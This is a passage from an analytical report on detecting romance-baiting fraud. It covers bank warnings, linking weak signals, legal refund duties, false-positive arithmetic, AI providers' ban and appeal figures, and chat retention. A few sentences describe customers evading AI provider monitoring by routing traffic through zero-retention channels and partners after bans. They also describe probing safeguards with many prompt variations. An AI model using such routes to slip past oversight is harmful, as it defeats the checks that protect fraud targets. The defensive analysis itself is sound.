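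Banks detect scams better when they combine details. In one case, a customer tried to pay the same new recipient five times in a day. Each amount was fairly low, but the repetition led the bank to hold the last two payments for staff to review, which prevented further losses. Other useful signs included a first purchase of cryptocurrency, and spending on dating sites by someone who then received a loan and sent it straight to a money transfer service. In a quarter of the cases, the scammer had pushed the victim to borrow money or sell assets.

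Some scammers told victims to open an account at a second firm. The first bank then saw a customer moving money to their own account, while the second firm had no record of the customer's normal behaviour to compare the later payments with. Helen's account at the cryptocurrency exchange has the same effect.

### Warnings, questions and delays

Detecting a scam helps Helen only if she stops paying. Banks have shown warnings before transfers for years, and researchers have tested different designs for them. Open Banking (2021), for example, ran an experiment in which participants received an email about a tax bill and decided whether to pay it. The experiment compared versions of an app that differed in whether they warned only about risky payments, offered buttons to cancel or call the bank, and stressed the money at stake. Another online trial, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and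 Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, tests tips and warnings just before the user confirms a payment.

Such experiments can show which design helps people spot a doubtful bill, but the results may not apply to Helen, because the participants haven't spent six weeks falling in love with the person they are paying.

In a survey of 2,000 British adults reported by Finextra, only a third said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. The fraud-prevention company Tunic Pay commissioned the survey and sells an alternative to such warnings, but the finding fits the Payment Systems Regulator's view that people stop noticing warnings they see too often. The regulator suggests reserving them for risky payments.

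The FCA's cases are the closest thing to direct evidence about people already attached to a scammer. In 42% of them, victims gave their bank misleading explanations, often under the scammer's influence. Some said they had met the person, and one produced forged documents. Scammers can also prepare targets for a warning. The network that OpenAI caught, for example, blamed a competitor for WhatsApp's action against the network's groups.

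Bank staff often accepted implausible stories. One customer sent £190,000 in 15 international payments, supposedly to buy property, and nobody asked for paperwork or asked why the money went to accounts in several names. Another told staff that a "partner" in the military could accept only cryptocurrency sent to Iraq, and showed them screenshots of the conversation. The bank spoke to this customer four times and let the payments continue. At a firm that relied on standard chat scripts, staff missed opportunities in nearly every case the FCA reviewed.

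The conversations that worked gave the victim something to check. In one, a staff member sent the customer accounts of other romance scams and asked them to look for similarities. By the time the staff member rang back, the customer had begun to suspect fraud. Other staff suggested searching online for the lover's photograph. Helen can dismiss a general warning because she doesn't think of Mark as a stranger, but she would find it harder to explain a search result showing that his photograph is of a Canadian dentist.

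The review can't show how often questioning works, because these successes are individual cases and the FCA chose only cases in which the victim had lost money. A single conversation may not be enough. One firm in the review called a victim 11 times over six weeks. Under the Banking Protocol, British banks can also ask the police to speak to a customer, but firms told the FCA that even this sometimes fails.

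Delays have similar limits. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reason to suspect fraud. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of adults said they would accept slight delays in return for security, but three quarters of those in the Tunic Pay survey doubted that 72-hour delays would prevent fraud. Both groups could be right, because a pause helps someone whom a scammer has rushed, but Helen has already waited 41 days, and Mark can use three more to reassure her. The delay is useful mainly if the bank uses it to investigate and talk to her.

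Some firms went further and temporarily stopped a customer from adding new payees, lowered transfer limits or blocked online access. One firm closed a victim's account after everything else had failed, but a victim may then open another elsewhere.

### Linking weak signals

Each company's evidence may be too weak to act on, yet strong in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one relationship in 10,000 is fraudulent. Several women have reported Mark's dating profile, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 20. His messaging account is new and writes first to dozens of people who don't know each other, which has a ratio of 30. Helen takes out a loan and buys cryptocurrency for the first time, with a ratio of 25. On its own, none of these signs raises the probability of fraud above 0.3%. If they are independent, together they raise it to

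(20 × 30 × 25) ÷ (20 × 30 × 25 + 9,999) ≈ 60%.

Signals from different companies may be more independent of each other than several signs from one conversation, because each company observes a different activity. However, they can still share an innocent cause, such as a recent move abroad.

It is harder to show that the three signals concern the same relationship. Mark's phone number might link his dating profile to his WhatsApp account, but nothing in Helen's payment to the exchange identifies him. Helen is the only link between all three companies, so they would have to share information about her.

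Most existing schemes avoid this by sharing information about scammers. Match Group uses patterns from one of its services to detect scams on the others. It also helped found the Tech Against Scams Coalition, whose members, including social platforms, dating services and financial technology companies, exchange information about scam networks and fraudulent payments. WhatsApp similarly gave OpenAI a lead about the Poipet network. One confirmed scam account can expose many more, as Khilar's experiment with known suspects suggested. If Helen reports Mark, the dating service can warn the other 39 women.

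Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, runs APP Victim Check, a scheme through which firms can tell each other that a customer has been defrauded before. This could be valuable, since in 15% of the FCA's cases the customer had already been a fraud victim while with the same firm. However, firms can't use it to find people during their first scam.

A phone can sometimes combine the signals without companies exchanging data. Google (2025) announced a pilot of this in May with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. If someone opens their banking app while sharing their screen during a call with an unknown number, the phone warns them and offers to end the call. Each action is normal on its own, but doing both during a call with a stranger is a strong sign of fraud. The same method could link a romance to a payment, but once Helen has saved Mark's number, the phone no longer treats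 him as an unknown caller.

Relatives may have the most useful information. In several of the FCA's cases, family members told the bank about the fraud, but the bank was reluctant to act because they had no authority over the account. A bank can't discuss a customer's finances with these relatives, but it could treat their warnings as a reason to look more closely at the account.

### Legal duties

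British law gives romance-fraud victims the strongest right to a refund. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending money themselves. The limit is £85,000 per case, according to FF News' *Banks’ Scam Warnings Failing to Stop Customers from Taking Risks*. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. They can refuse to pay if the customer was grossly negligent, but ignoring a warning isn't automatically gross negligence.

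| Place | Refund for money the victim chose to send | Duties and powers to prevent fraud |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes, for domestic bank transfers, with exceptions | Banks must avoid foreseeable harm; online services must reduce the risk of fraud |
| EU | Generally no; banks refund payments the customer did not authorise | Euro-area banks must check that the payee's name matches the account |
| Australia | Only if a company broke its duties | Regulated companies must take reasonable steps against scams |
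| Singapore | Not for romance or investment scams | Police can order banks to restrict a target's account |
| US | Generally no; federal law covers unauthorised electronic transfers | Banks must report suspicious activity; the FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices |

The British rule suits ordinary romance fraud better than romance-baiting because it covers domestic transfers to an account that someone else controls. Helen pays into an exchange account in her own name, and the theft happens in the later transfer of coins, which the rule doesn't cover. Victims also have to know about the rule, and only 23% of adults in the regulator's survey had heard of it. In the same survey, 39% of recent victims got nothing back. Most of those victims had lost under £200, so the figures are weak evidence about large romance frauds.

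UK banks also have a duty to prevent fraud. The law firm Linklaters notes that FCA guidance counts losses from inadequate scam detection, or from badly designed and untested warnings, as an example of the foreseeable harm banks must avoid. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services where users meet or message each other to assess and reduce the risk of fraud.

EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a new payments regulation, which will apply after a transition period. It lets banks recover money from platforms that leave reported fraud online. It also extends refunds to customers deceived by someone impersonating their bank, but those deceived by a fake romantic partner would still usually have no right to one.

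Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, relies more on preventing scams than on refunding victims. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says the law requires reasonable steps that can include warnings and holding payments. The law can cover banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, but it binds an industry only after the government designates that industry.

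Singapore's police have the power best suited to a target who won't believe a warning. Since July 2025, they have been able to order banks to restrict that person's account for up to 30 days, and to extend the order. Singapore's separate loss-sharing scheme, in force since December 2024, covers phishing but not payments victims make knowingly.

### Who should do more

Banks object that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. Vixio's *FCA Findings Bolster Case for Wider Liability in Tackling Romance Fraud* uses the regulator's findings to argue that responsibility should extend beyond banks. This is persuasive, because a platform that bears none of the loss has less reason to spend money on preventing it. But banks have not always used their own safeguards well. Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* found that banks under an earlier voluntary code were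 refusing refunds because customers had ignored a warning, which meant a bank could benefit from showing a warning even if nobody followed it.

Careful intervention is expensive, especially when it takes 11 calls. Police in London put the average loss to romance fraud at £11,222. If each call costs a bank £50 (an invented figure), the calls pay for themselves as long as at least one in 224 prevents an average loss. This ignores the inconvenience to the other 223 customers. It also assumes that the bank would have had to refund the victim. In the US, most of the saving would go to the customer, so the bank has a weaker financial reason to make the call.

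Messaging companies object that they can't be responsible for text they can't read. On-device detection, contact patterns and users' reports partly answer this objection, because none of them require the company to break its encryption. But a service that had to repay every victim might protect itself by blocking many unfamiliar senders, including sincere people like the other Mark. A duty to take reasonable steps, as in Australia, makes this less likely, but a victim then has to show that the company failed to take them.

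## False positives and their costs

The earlier messaging-service example showed that even a fairly accurate detector flags mostly innocent people when scammers are rare. How much harm those mistakes do depends on what the company does next.

### Precision from three numbers

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of N accounts, bN belong to scammers, and the detector flags a share r of them. The other (1 − b)N accounts are innocent, and it flags a share f of those. Precision is the scammers' share of all the flags. N cancels out, which leaves

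precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10 million accounts and that 1,000 of them (0.01%) run slow scams. Its detector catches 80% of the scam accounts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 800 scam accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, or 125 innocent accounts for every scam account. Only 0.8% of the flagged accounts are scams (its precision). Catching every scam account would raise the precision only to 1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would almost double it.

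The company could run a second check on the flagged accounts alone. If this check has a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 1% and errors that are independent of the first detector's, it keeps 720 scammers and about 1,000 innocent people. The precision is then

720 ÷ (720 + 1,000) ≈ 42%.

The second check is so effective because scammers are already 80 times as common among the accounts it examines as among all accounts. But it also clears 80 scammers by mistake, so 280 of the original 1,000 now escape detection.

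### Why a second check helps less than expected

The two checks are independent if the second flags 1% of the innocent people whom the first one flagged, the same share as among innocent people in general. But many of those people probably behave like scammers in some respect, for example by writing every day to a partner they have never met. A second check that reads the same messages will often flag them too.

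A correlation between the errors measures this overlap, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If two checks have the same false positive rate f and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the second one flags a share

f + ρ(1 − f)

of the first one's false positives. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among ten language models that judged whether answers were good. The average was 0.21, so the ten judges together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. These models were not looking for fraud, but the figure is useful as an illustration. With a correlation of 0.21, the second check would flag 22% of the first one's false positives instead of 1%. About 21,800 innocent people would remain, and the precision would be 3% instead of 42%.

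Buying the second check from another company may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated across vendors and across two kinds of AI judge, and that using one kind after the other brought only small gains. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

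A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. For example, if the first check covered the text of the chat, the second could use payment details. A human reviewer who reads the same chat and knows that software flagged it may repeat the software's mistake.

### How errors add up

Small error rates can become large when a company moves from messages to conversations, or from conversations to accounts. Suppose a filter wrongly flags a share f of innocent messages, and the company treats a whole conversation as suspicious if any message in it triggers the filter. If the errors are independent, the share of innocent conversations of n messages that it flags is

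1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages, a rule that flags a conversation for any flagged message will flag about 24% of innocent conversations of 280 messages. It would flag almost every innocent couple who exchanged 14,000 messages, as many as Mandy and the fake boxing promoter did. Similarly, if a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent conversations, a rule that flags an account for any flagged conversation will flag 22% of innocent accounts that have 50 conversations.

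Gressel and colleagues tested commercial filters on dialogues of about 280 turns and counted a dialogue as flagged if any turn was flagged. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues because of harmless messages. An error rate of 0.07% per turn is enough to explain that result.

The formula assumes that errors occur at random across messages. In practice they cluster, because a couple whose teasing the filter mistakes for harassment will probably tease each other that way again. With clustering, the rule flags fewer couples, but it is likely to flag the same ones again soon after someone clears them.

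For larger units, a company should therefore combine the evidence before deciding, most simply by requiring several flags. The table assumes that the filter flags 0.1% of innocent messages and 2% of scammers' messages. The 2% figure is also invented, and it is high for the courtship stage, when scammers' messages may look identical to innocent ones.

| Flags required in 280 messages | Innocent conversations flagged | Scams flagged |
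|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 92% |

Requiring three flagged conversations removes nearly 99% of the false positives but loses about 8% of the scams. For accounts with 50 conversations, it reduces the share of innocent accounts caught from 22% to 0.2%.

Using a fixed number of flags as the threshold still fails when conversations vary in length, since a couple with 14,000 messages would collect about 14 flags by chance. The threshold has to rise with the amount of text. A pooled score, such as the running likelihood ratio described earlier, improves on this by also using messages that were slightly suspicious but never triggered a flag. Forty conversations that are each slightly odd in the same way can then count for more than one that happens to contain an alarming phrase.

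### Who gets flagged by mistake

Some innocent people are much more likely than others to look like scammers.

| Person | What resembles a scam | What could clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in a long-distance relationship | Daily affection, postponed visits, money for flights | A long shared history, with money moving both ways |
| Someone writing in a second language | Asks a chatbot to translate love letters or make them warmer | One recipient and one consistent life story |
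| A novelist or role-player | Writes as a charming character who lies about money | No real person receives the messages as genuine |
| A companion-app user | Exchanges endearments with a persona and pays for it | The app tells users that the persona is an AI |
| A matchmaker | Drafts friendly letters to many strangers | Real clients who can confirm the work |
| A scam target asking for advice | Pastes in a scammer's messages | The question that accompanies them |
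| A fraud researcher | Generates scam scripts and deceptive personas | A university or employer who can confirm the project |

No company has published how often it wrongly flags each of these groups. Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) examined innocent conversations that the company's safety classifiers had flagged, including requests for help with CVs, statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and advice on choosing profile pictures. The researchers thought that CVs triggered the classifiers because they contain so much personal information. Scam workers setting up dating profiles need the same kind of help choosing pictures as honest single people do. Anthropic's current classifiers may no longer make these mistakes.

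*GLiGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a newer safety classifier, which occasionally flags innocent prompts about romantic interest because it does not reliably distinguish mentioning a sensitive subject from endorsing something harmful.

Adnan and colleagues wrote 76 innocent conversations that begin the way scams do, and their detector wrongly flagged five. Two of the five were among the ten "wrong number" chats, in which one stranger kept a friendly conversation going, and a third involved a relative who really did need money. The set included no online courtships, which a romance-fraud detector would most often mistake for scams.

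The error rate can also vary by language. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier version of its moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. The company replaced it that September with a version that did better in 98% of the languages tested. The error rate for a language such as Tagalog could still be much higher than the average, so a company should measure each language separately.

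Many scam targets probably ask chatbots for advice. OpenAI's upper estimate, mentioned earlier, is that ChatGPT is used this way three times for every time a scammer uses it. At that ratio, if a classifier flagged scam messages without distinguishing targets from scammers, three out of four of its flags would be wrong. These mistakes would also be unusually harmful. If Helen lost her account because she pasted in Mark's request for £4,000, she would lose an adviser just as she had begun to doubt Mark.

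Researchers can look more suspicious than scammers. Gressel and colleagues created dialogues and a persona for their tests that a model provider could easily mistake for the work of a well-organised scam office. In a computer security case, OpenAI banned a researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

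### The coerced scam worker

A trafficked scam worker's account is a hard case. Flagging it is correct, because the account is part of a fraud and leaving it open exposes targets to losses, but the person typing may be a captive. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds keep workers in debt by inflating charges, and one had received a bill for "breathing seaside air". They also said that compounds threaten workers with violence for missing quotas.

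Closing the account protects targets, but a worker who loses access to a chatbot may miss a quota. The provider can't easily ask whether the worker needs help, because some of the software sold to compounds lets overseers read what workers write. Reporting the worker to the local police could be useless or dangerous, since compound managers arrange for local authorities to protect them.

Gressel and colleagues recommend that governments treat people who were forced into fraud as victims, with legal immunity and help to rebuild their lives. For an AI company, this suggests separating the decision about the account from any judgement about its user. The company can ban the account for fraud and keep the records. If the chats mention confinement, debts or escape, it can pass them to trafficking investigators outside the area and state clearly that the user may be a victim. The worker would still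 be in the compound, and when several people share a login, the company will often not know who wrote each message.

### Matching the action to the evidence

A company that suspects fraud has several options besides a ban. The more an action would hurt an innocent person, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

| Action | Cost to an innocent person | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the account more closely | Some loss of privacy | Weak |
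| Warn the people it writes to | Embarrassment, perhaps a damaged friendship | Weak |
| Slow it down, by limiting new contacts or holding a payment | Delay and inconvenience | Moderate |
| Have a person review it | A stranger reads private messages | Moderate |
| Ban it | Lost contacts, records and paid services | Strong, after review |
| Report its user to the police | An investigation, perhaps an arrest | Very strong, and specific to that person |

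Limits on new contacts are attractive because they hinder scammers more than anyone else. An account that may write to only ten new people a day cannot send "wrong number" texts in bulk, but a couple who write only to each other would not notice the limit. The limit does little against a scammer who has already found enough targets.

An expected-cost calculation can set a threshold for each action. Let p be the probability that a flagged account is fraudulent. Let B be the loss that the action prevents if it is, and C the harm that the action causes if it isn't. On average, acting is better than doing nothing if

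pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose first, again with invented figures, that the response is to warn everyone the account writes to. If the account is fraudulent, the warning prevents only £1,000 of losses on average, because many targets will ignore it. If the account is innocent, the warning causes £5 worth of annoyance and embarrassment. Warning people is therefore worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 5 ÷ 1,005, or 0.5%. The first detector's precision of 0.8% is just high enough, although more than 99% of the warnings would be wrong.

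A ban prevents more loss, say £5,000, before the scammer opens another account, but it also does much more harm to an innocent user, say £1,000 in lost work and contacts. Bans therefore do more good than harm only if more than 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or 17%, of the flagged accounts belong to scammers. Banning on the first detector's flags would do far more harm than good, but a precision of 42% is well above the threshold.

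That result should cause some discomfort, because the company would be banning 1,000 innocent people to remove 720 scammers. The calculation counts a pound lost by a banned user as equal to a pound saved for a target, and the banned users never agreed to this. It also compares a ban only with doing nothing. Suppose instead a person reviews each flagged account for £20 before any ban, and reviewers confirm 90% of the scammers and clear 95% of the innocent users. The table gives the average net benefit per flagged account.

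| Action | After the first detector (0.8% precision) | After both checks (42% precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Warn contacts | +£3 | +£416 |
| Ban at once | −£952 | +£1,512 |
| Review, then ban if confirmed | −£34 | +£1,835 |

Reviewing accounts that both checks flag is better than banning them immediately. It leads to bans for 648 scammers and about 50 innocent people, a precision of 93%. Reviewing every account that the first detector flags would cost £2 million and still end in 5,000 wrongful bans. The best policy in this example is therefore to warn on the first flag and review only accounts that both checks flag.

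Human reviewers may not be as accurate as this assumes. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 people to judge 12 conversations without help. They identified 73.5% of the scams but recognised only 49.5% of the innocent conversations as safe. An answer of "not sure" counted as a failure. If reviewers cleared only half of the innocent users, the 50 wrongful bans would become 500. Trained staff who can check payments and other conversations should do better than volunteers reading text. But reviewers who worry more about missing a scam than about banning an innocent user will also tend not to clear innocent users.

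Even 93% precision is too low for automatic reports to the police, because about one report in 14 would concern an innocent person. OpenAI's 2024 report describes a more careful process for suspected images of child abuse. Software removes the image temporarily, a human moderator reviews it, and the company reports it to the responsible American organisation only if the moderator finds it illegal. A company could handle fraud similarly, letting software impose restrictions that are reversible within hours and leaving bans and police reports to people.

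In its general rules, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, access limits and termination among the possible actions. Which one OpenAI takes depends partly on the severity of the violation and on earlier violations. The 2024 report adds that an automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, while the violations that could end an account typically come from manual review. This division is sensible, but repeated violations are weaker evidence than they seem if the same harmless habit causes all of them.

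If a company warns the owner of a suspicious account, an honest user can explain or stop, but a scammer learns what to change to avoid detection. Warning the target doesn't carry this risk unless the target shows the warning to the scammer, which people in love sometimes do.

### What ban and appeal figures measure

AI companies ban far more accounts than their published fraud cases suggest. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). In the latest reported period, January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares these latest figures with those for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

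| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals | Overturned as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Growth was uneven. Anthropic (2025) reported only 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. Bans then rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and don't separate out fraud.

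It is tempting to read 0.37% as the share of bans that were wrong. But a wrongful ban becomes an overturned one only if the user appeals and the reviewer agrees. If e is the share of bans that are wrong, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s the share of their appeals that succeed, then

overturned share of bans = e × a × s.

In Anthropic's figures, 0.37% of bans were overturned on appeal. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, about 0.9% of bans were wrong. If only 5% appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, about 15% were wrong. Many people with free accounts probably open another instead of appealing, and a target who used the chatbot in secret may not want to explain why they used it. Some scammers may also win their appeals, which would make these estimates too high.

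The overall error rate can also understate the rate for ordinary users. Resellers and scam offices register accounts in bulk and have little reason to appeal each ban. If 10 million of the 11.4 million bans hit accounts of this kind, all the wrongful bans would fall among the other 1.4 million, and the error rate for ordinary users would be about eight times the overall rate.

The true share of banned accounts that are innocent would be one minus the precision, not the false positive rate. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of innocent accounts that the company examined and left alone.

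OpenAI publishes less information about bans and appeals than Anthropic does. Its *Trust & transparency* page has totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but no worldwide total for bans or appeals. Its filings under the EU's Digital Services Act cover complaints from EU users only. The filings also count warnings as suspensions, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so they would be a poor basis for comparison with Anthropic.

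Some wrongful suspensions never appear in appeal statistics. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, records that a fault wrongly suspended some users on 5 June 2026. OpenAI restored their accounts in bulk by the next morning, whether or not they had appealed.

An appeal can also fail for reasons unrelated to guilt. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) complained that this restoration excluded users who had appealed quickly and lost. OpenAI's staff replied that Madbaron's own ban came a day before the fault and that a specialist team had reviewed it by hand, but they confirmed that support could not reopen a final decision.

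A larger dispute followed in November, when many ChatGPT users reported losing their accounts without warning. Some were paying $200 a month, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026). They also lost access to their chat histories and work. OpenAI directed them to its appeals process but didn't publish the number of bans or explain them. 机器之心 found that many of the reports came from people who had shared accounts or resold access, though others said they had only used ChatGPT normally. These reports can't show how many of the bans were mistakes.

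Appeals Centre Europe independently reviews disputes between users and social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when users challenged more than 5,000 account suspensions that fell within the centre's scope. Suspected fraud was among the most common grounds for suspension. The centre could properly review fewer than 150 of these cases because the platforms rarely supplied the relevant content. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases it reviewed. This rate can't be applied to suspensions in general, because only users who felt wronged complained and the platforms chose what to send.

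The centre's other decisions suggest that platforms mistakenly remove legitimate content as fraud and also leave fraudulent content up. It disagreed with 19 of 33 platform decisions to remove content as fraudulent and 36 of 45 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as fraud.

Slow scams would be especially hard for such a body to judge. In suspension cases, it asks the platform for the last piece of content that broke the rules. If a company bans Mark because 40 women received the same life story, his last message may be "Good morning! Did you sleep any better?" A reviewer who saw only that message would restore the account. For a fair appeal, the company would have to disclose the pattern behind the ban, which would also help scammers avoid future bans.

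To measure its error rate, a company could have experienced investigators review a random sample of its bans, whether or not the users had appealed. If they found 50 mistakes in 1,000 romance-fraud bans, the true error rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. OpenAI's 2024 report says that human raters periodically check the accuracy of its automated systems, so the company may already have some such figures, but the report does not include them.

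## Privacy costs of each level of monitoring

A company that rechecked a sample of its bans would have to read the private messages of people it had banned by mistake. Detection also intrudes on privacy, because the signs that distinguish Mark from a sincere partner emerge over weeks or across many conversations. To find them, a company has to keep private messages, or data drawn from them, and link people to one another in its records.

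### What each level has to store

| Level | What the company stores | For how long | Who may read it | Whom it links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Nothing after the check, except a record of any flag | Seconds | Nobody, unless the message triggers a flag | Nobody |
| Conversation | The messages, or a running summary or score | As long as the courtship, often months | Reviewers, after a flag | The two people talking |
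| Account | Past conversations, or facts and scores drawn from them | Weeks to months | Reviewers, who may open every conversation on a flagged account | The account holder and everyone they write to |
| Cross-account | Payment and network details, plus data for comparing texts | Months, for innocent accounts too | Investigators, and sometimes other companies or the police | Account holders who may never have met |

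The higher levels of monitoring don't always require reading messages. A list of Mark's contacts can show a messaging service that he writes to 40 women who don't know each other. But a contact list can be as private as the messages, since it may reveal an affair or contact with a divorce lawyer. The service also has to keep data on innocent accounts, because it can't recognise unusual activity without a record of normal activity.

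Chatbot logs also contain private messages from the scam's targets. When a scam worker pastes in Helen's message about her sister and asks for a warm reply, the provider stores words that Helen wrote for Mark alone. She may have no account with the provider, and she can't delete the chat because it belongs to the worker. In the invented office described earlier, where workers share logins, a reviewer who opened one chatbot account could find messages from 400 targets, including some that mention illnesses, debts or sex.

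Ordinary users also give chatbots personal data about other people. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that the company processes such data whenever a user supplies it, for example by asking for a summary of an email from a named contact. A scam worker, however, supplies the data in order to rob the person it describes.

Helen also has reasons to want the log kept. It may contain the best evidence of what happened to her, and it might let someone warn her. She would probably want the provider to keep it for a limited time and show it to very few people.

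### How long companies keep chats

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and answers for up to 30 days when developers' programs use its models through its API. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention rules for ordinary Claude users, and its *Covered Models* gives those for its most capable models. Google has separate rules for its Gemini app, for small developers (Google's *Abuse monitoring*) and for Google Cloud customers.

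| Company | Service | Normal retention | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API | Up to 30 days | If the law requires it, or to protect the service or other people |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, and their risk scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic | Most capable models, for businesses | At least 30 days | During a safety investigation, or if the law requires it |
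| Google | Gemini app | 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Chats that people have reviewed, up to 3 years |
| Google | Gemini API | 55 days | – |
| Google | Google Cloud, most Google models | None, unless a classifier detects suspicious activity | Logged prompts up to 90 days |

A mistaken flag can prolong the loss of privacy by years. If a classifier wrongly marks a couple's letters as a violation, Anthropic may keep the letters for two years and the classifier's score for seven.

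Each company also allows some human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who examine a flagged account or conversation along with the surrounding chat and the user's behaviour over time. Google's reviewers read a sample of Gemini app chats to improve the service. If a user turns off saved activity, Google does not use their future chats for this purpose, but people may still review them for safety.

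Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the most detailed controls. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a business's retained chats. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for specific reasons, such as an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review by default. A bank can therefore get protection that Helen can't get when she asks the Gemini app whether Mark is genuine.

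These periods are shorter than many slow scams. Suppose Mark uses a chatbot to polish all six of his messages to Helen. When he asks for £4,000 on day 41, a 30-day log goes back only to day 11. It contains the move to WhatsApp, the remark about his savings, the June flights and the request, but not his excuse for not meeting (day 2) or the message about Helen's sister (day 10). A 72-hour log would contain only the request, and a 55-day log would contain all six messages.

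Account-level monitoring can partly make up for keeping logs only briefly. If a worker starts courting someone new every day and each courtship takes six weeks, a single day's log contains every stage of the fraud, each with a different target. A provider could then recognise the campaign without storing the whole of any courtship. This fails if a senior colleague handles the requests for money from another account, or if the worker uses the chatbot only for occasional translations.

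### Zero data retention

Some businesses can't accept even a 30-day log. A hospital may have promised its patients that no outside company will store their records, and a law firm has to protect its clients' secrets. Under zero data retention, the provider processes a request and then discards the prompt and the answer. OpenAI's only exception is for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review.

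Some monitoring continues under zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks evaluate each interaction separately. Software like that of Gressel and colleagues resends an autonomous persona's instructions and a record of the chat whenever it needs a reply, so a check on a single request could examine much of the conversation. But it couldn't reveal that the same customer was running thousands of other personas, or that this one had told another target a different story.

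Zero retention thus removes the account history that slow detection depends on most, and some customers have exploited this. In Anthropic's biology case, the research platform sent its traffic through a zero-retention service to hide the content. A real-time classifier still blocked the request that exposed the platform, but after the bans its users kept reaching Claude through partners that had zero-retention arrangements. The developers had also used Claude for supporting work outside the zero-retention channel, and investigators may have learned much of what they know from that traffic. A scam office could hide its romantic messages in the same way and still expose itself if it handled its programming or staff records outside the zero-retention channel.

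From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day data retention for its strongest models, the Mythos class, including for businesses that had zero retention on older models. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as an attempt to defeat a safeguard by sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt.

Customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that some regulated businesses couldn't use the models and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Willing attributes part of the difficulty to European data protection law, which doesn't forbid a 30-day log outright but does require a company to justify one. In August, OpenAI announced a way to monitor its most advanced models without retaining business data. Axios' *OpenAI previews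 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule. Within about two weeks, Anthropic announced a similar system and offered eligible customers zero retention until it was ready.

As of November 2026, Anthropic still retains data from these models for 30 days by default. The temporary exemption covers businesses' internal applications, which would exclude a dating app that talks to the public, although some products built on Claude may pass the option on to their business customers. The dispute has limited relevance to romance fraud because Anthropic found none of its fraud cases on these models. Older Claude models can also write good love letters, and eligible customers can still use them with zero retention.

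### Designs that reveal less

Privacy-preserving designs try to detect patterns without letting staff read everyone's messages. Each design discards some information, often including what a detector would need to catch slow fraud.

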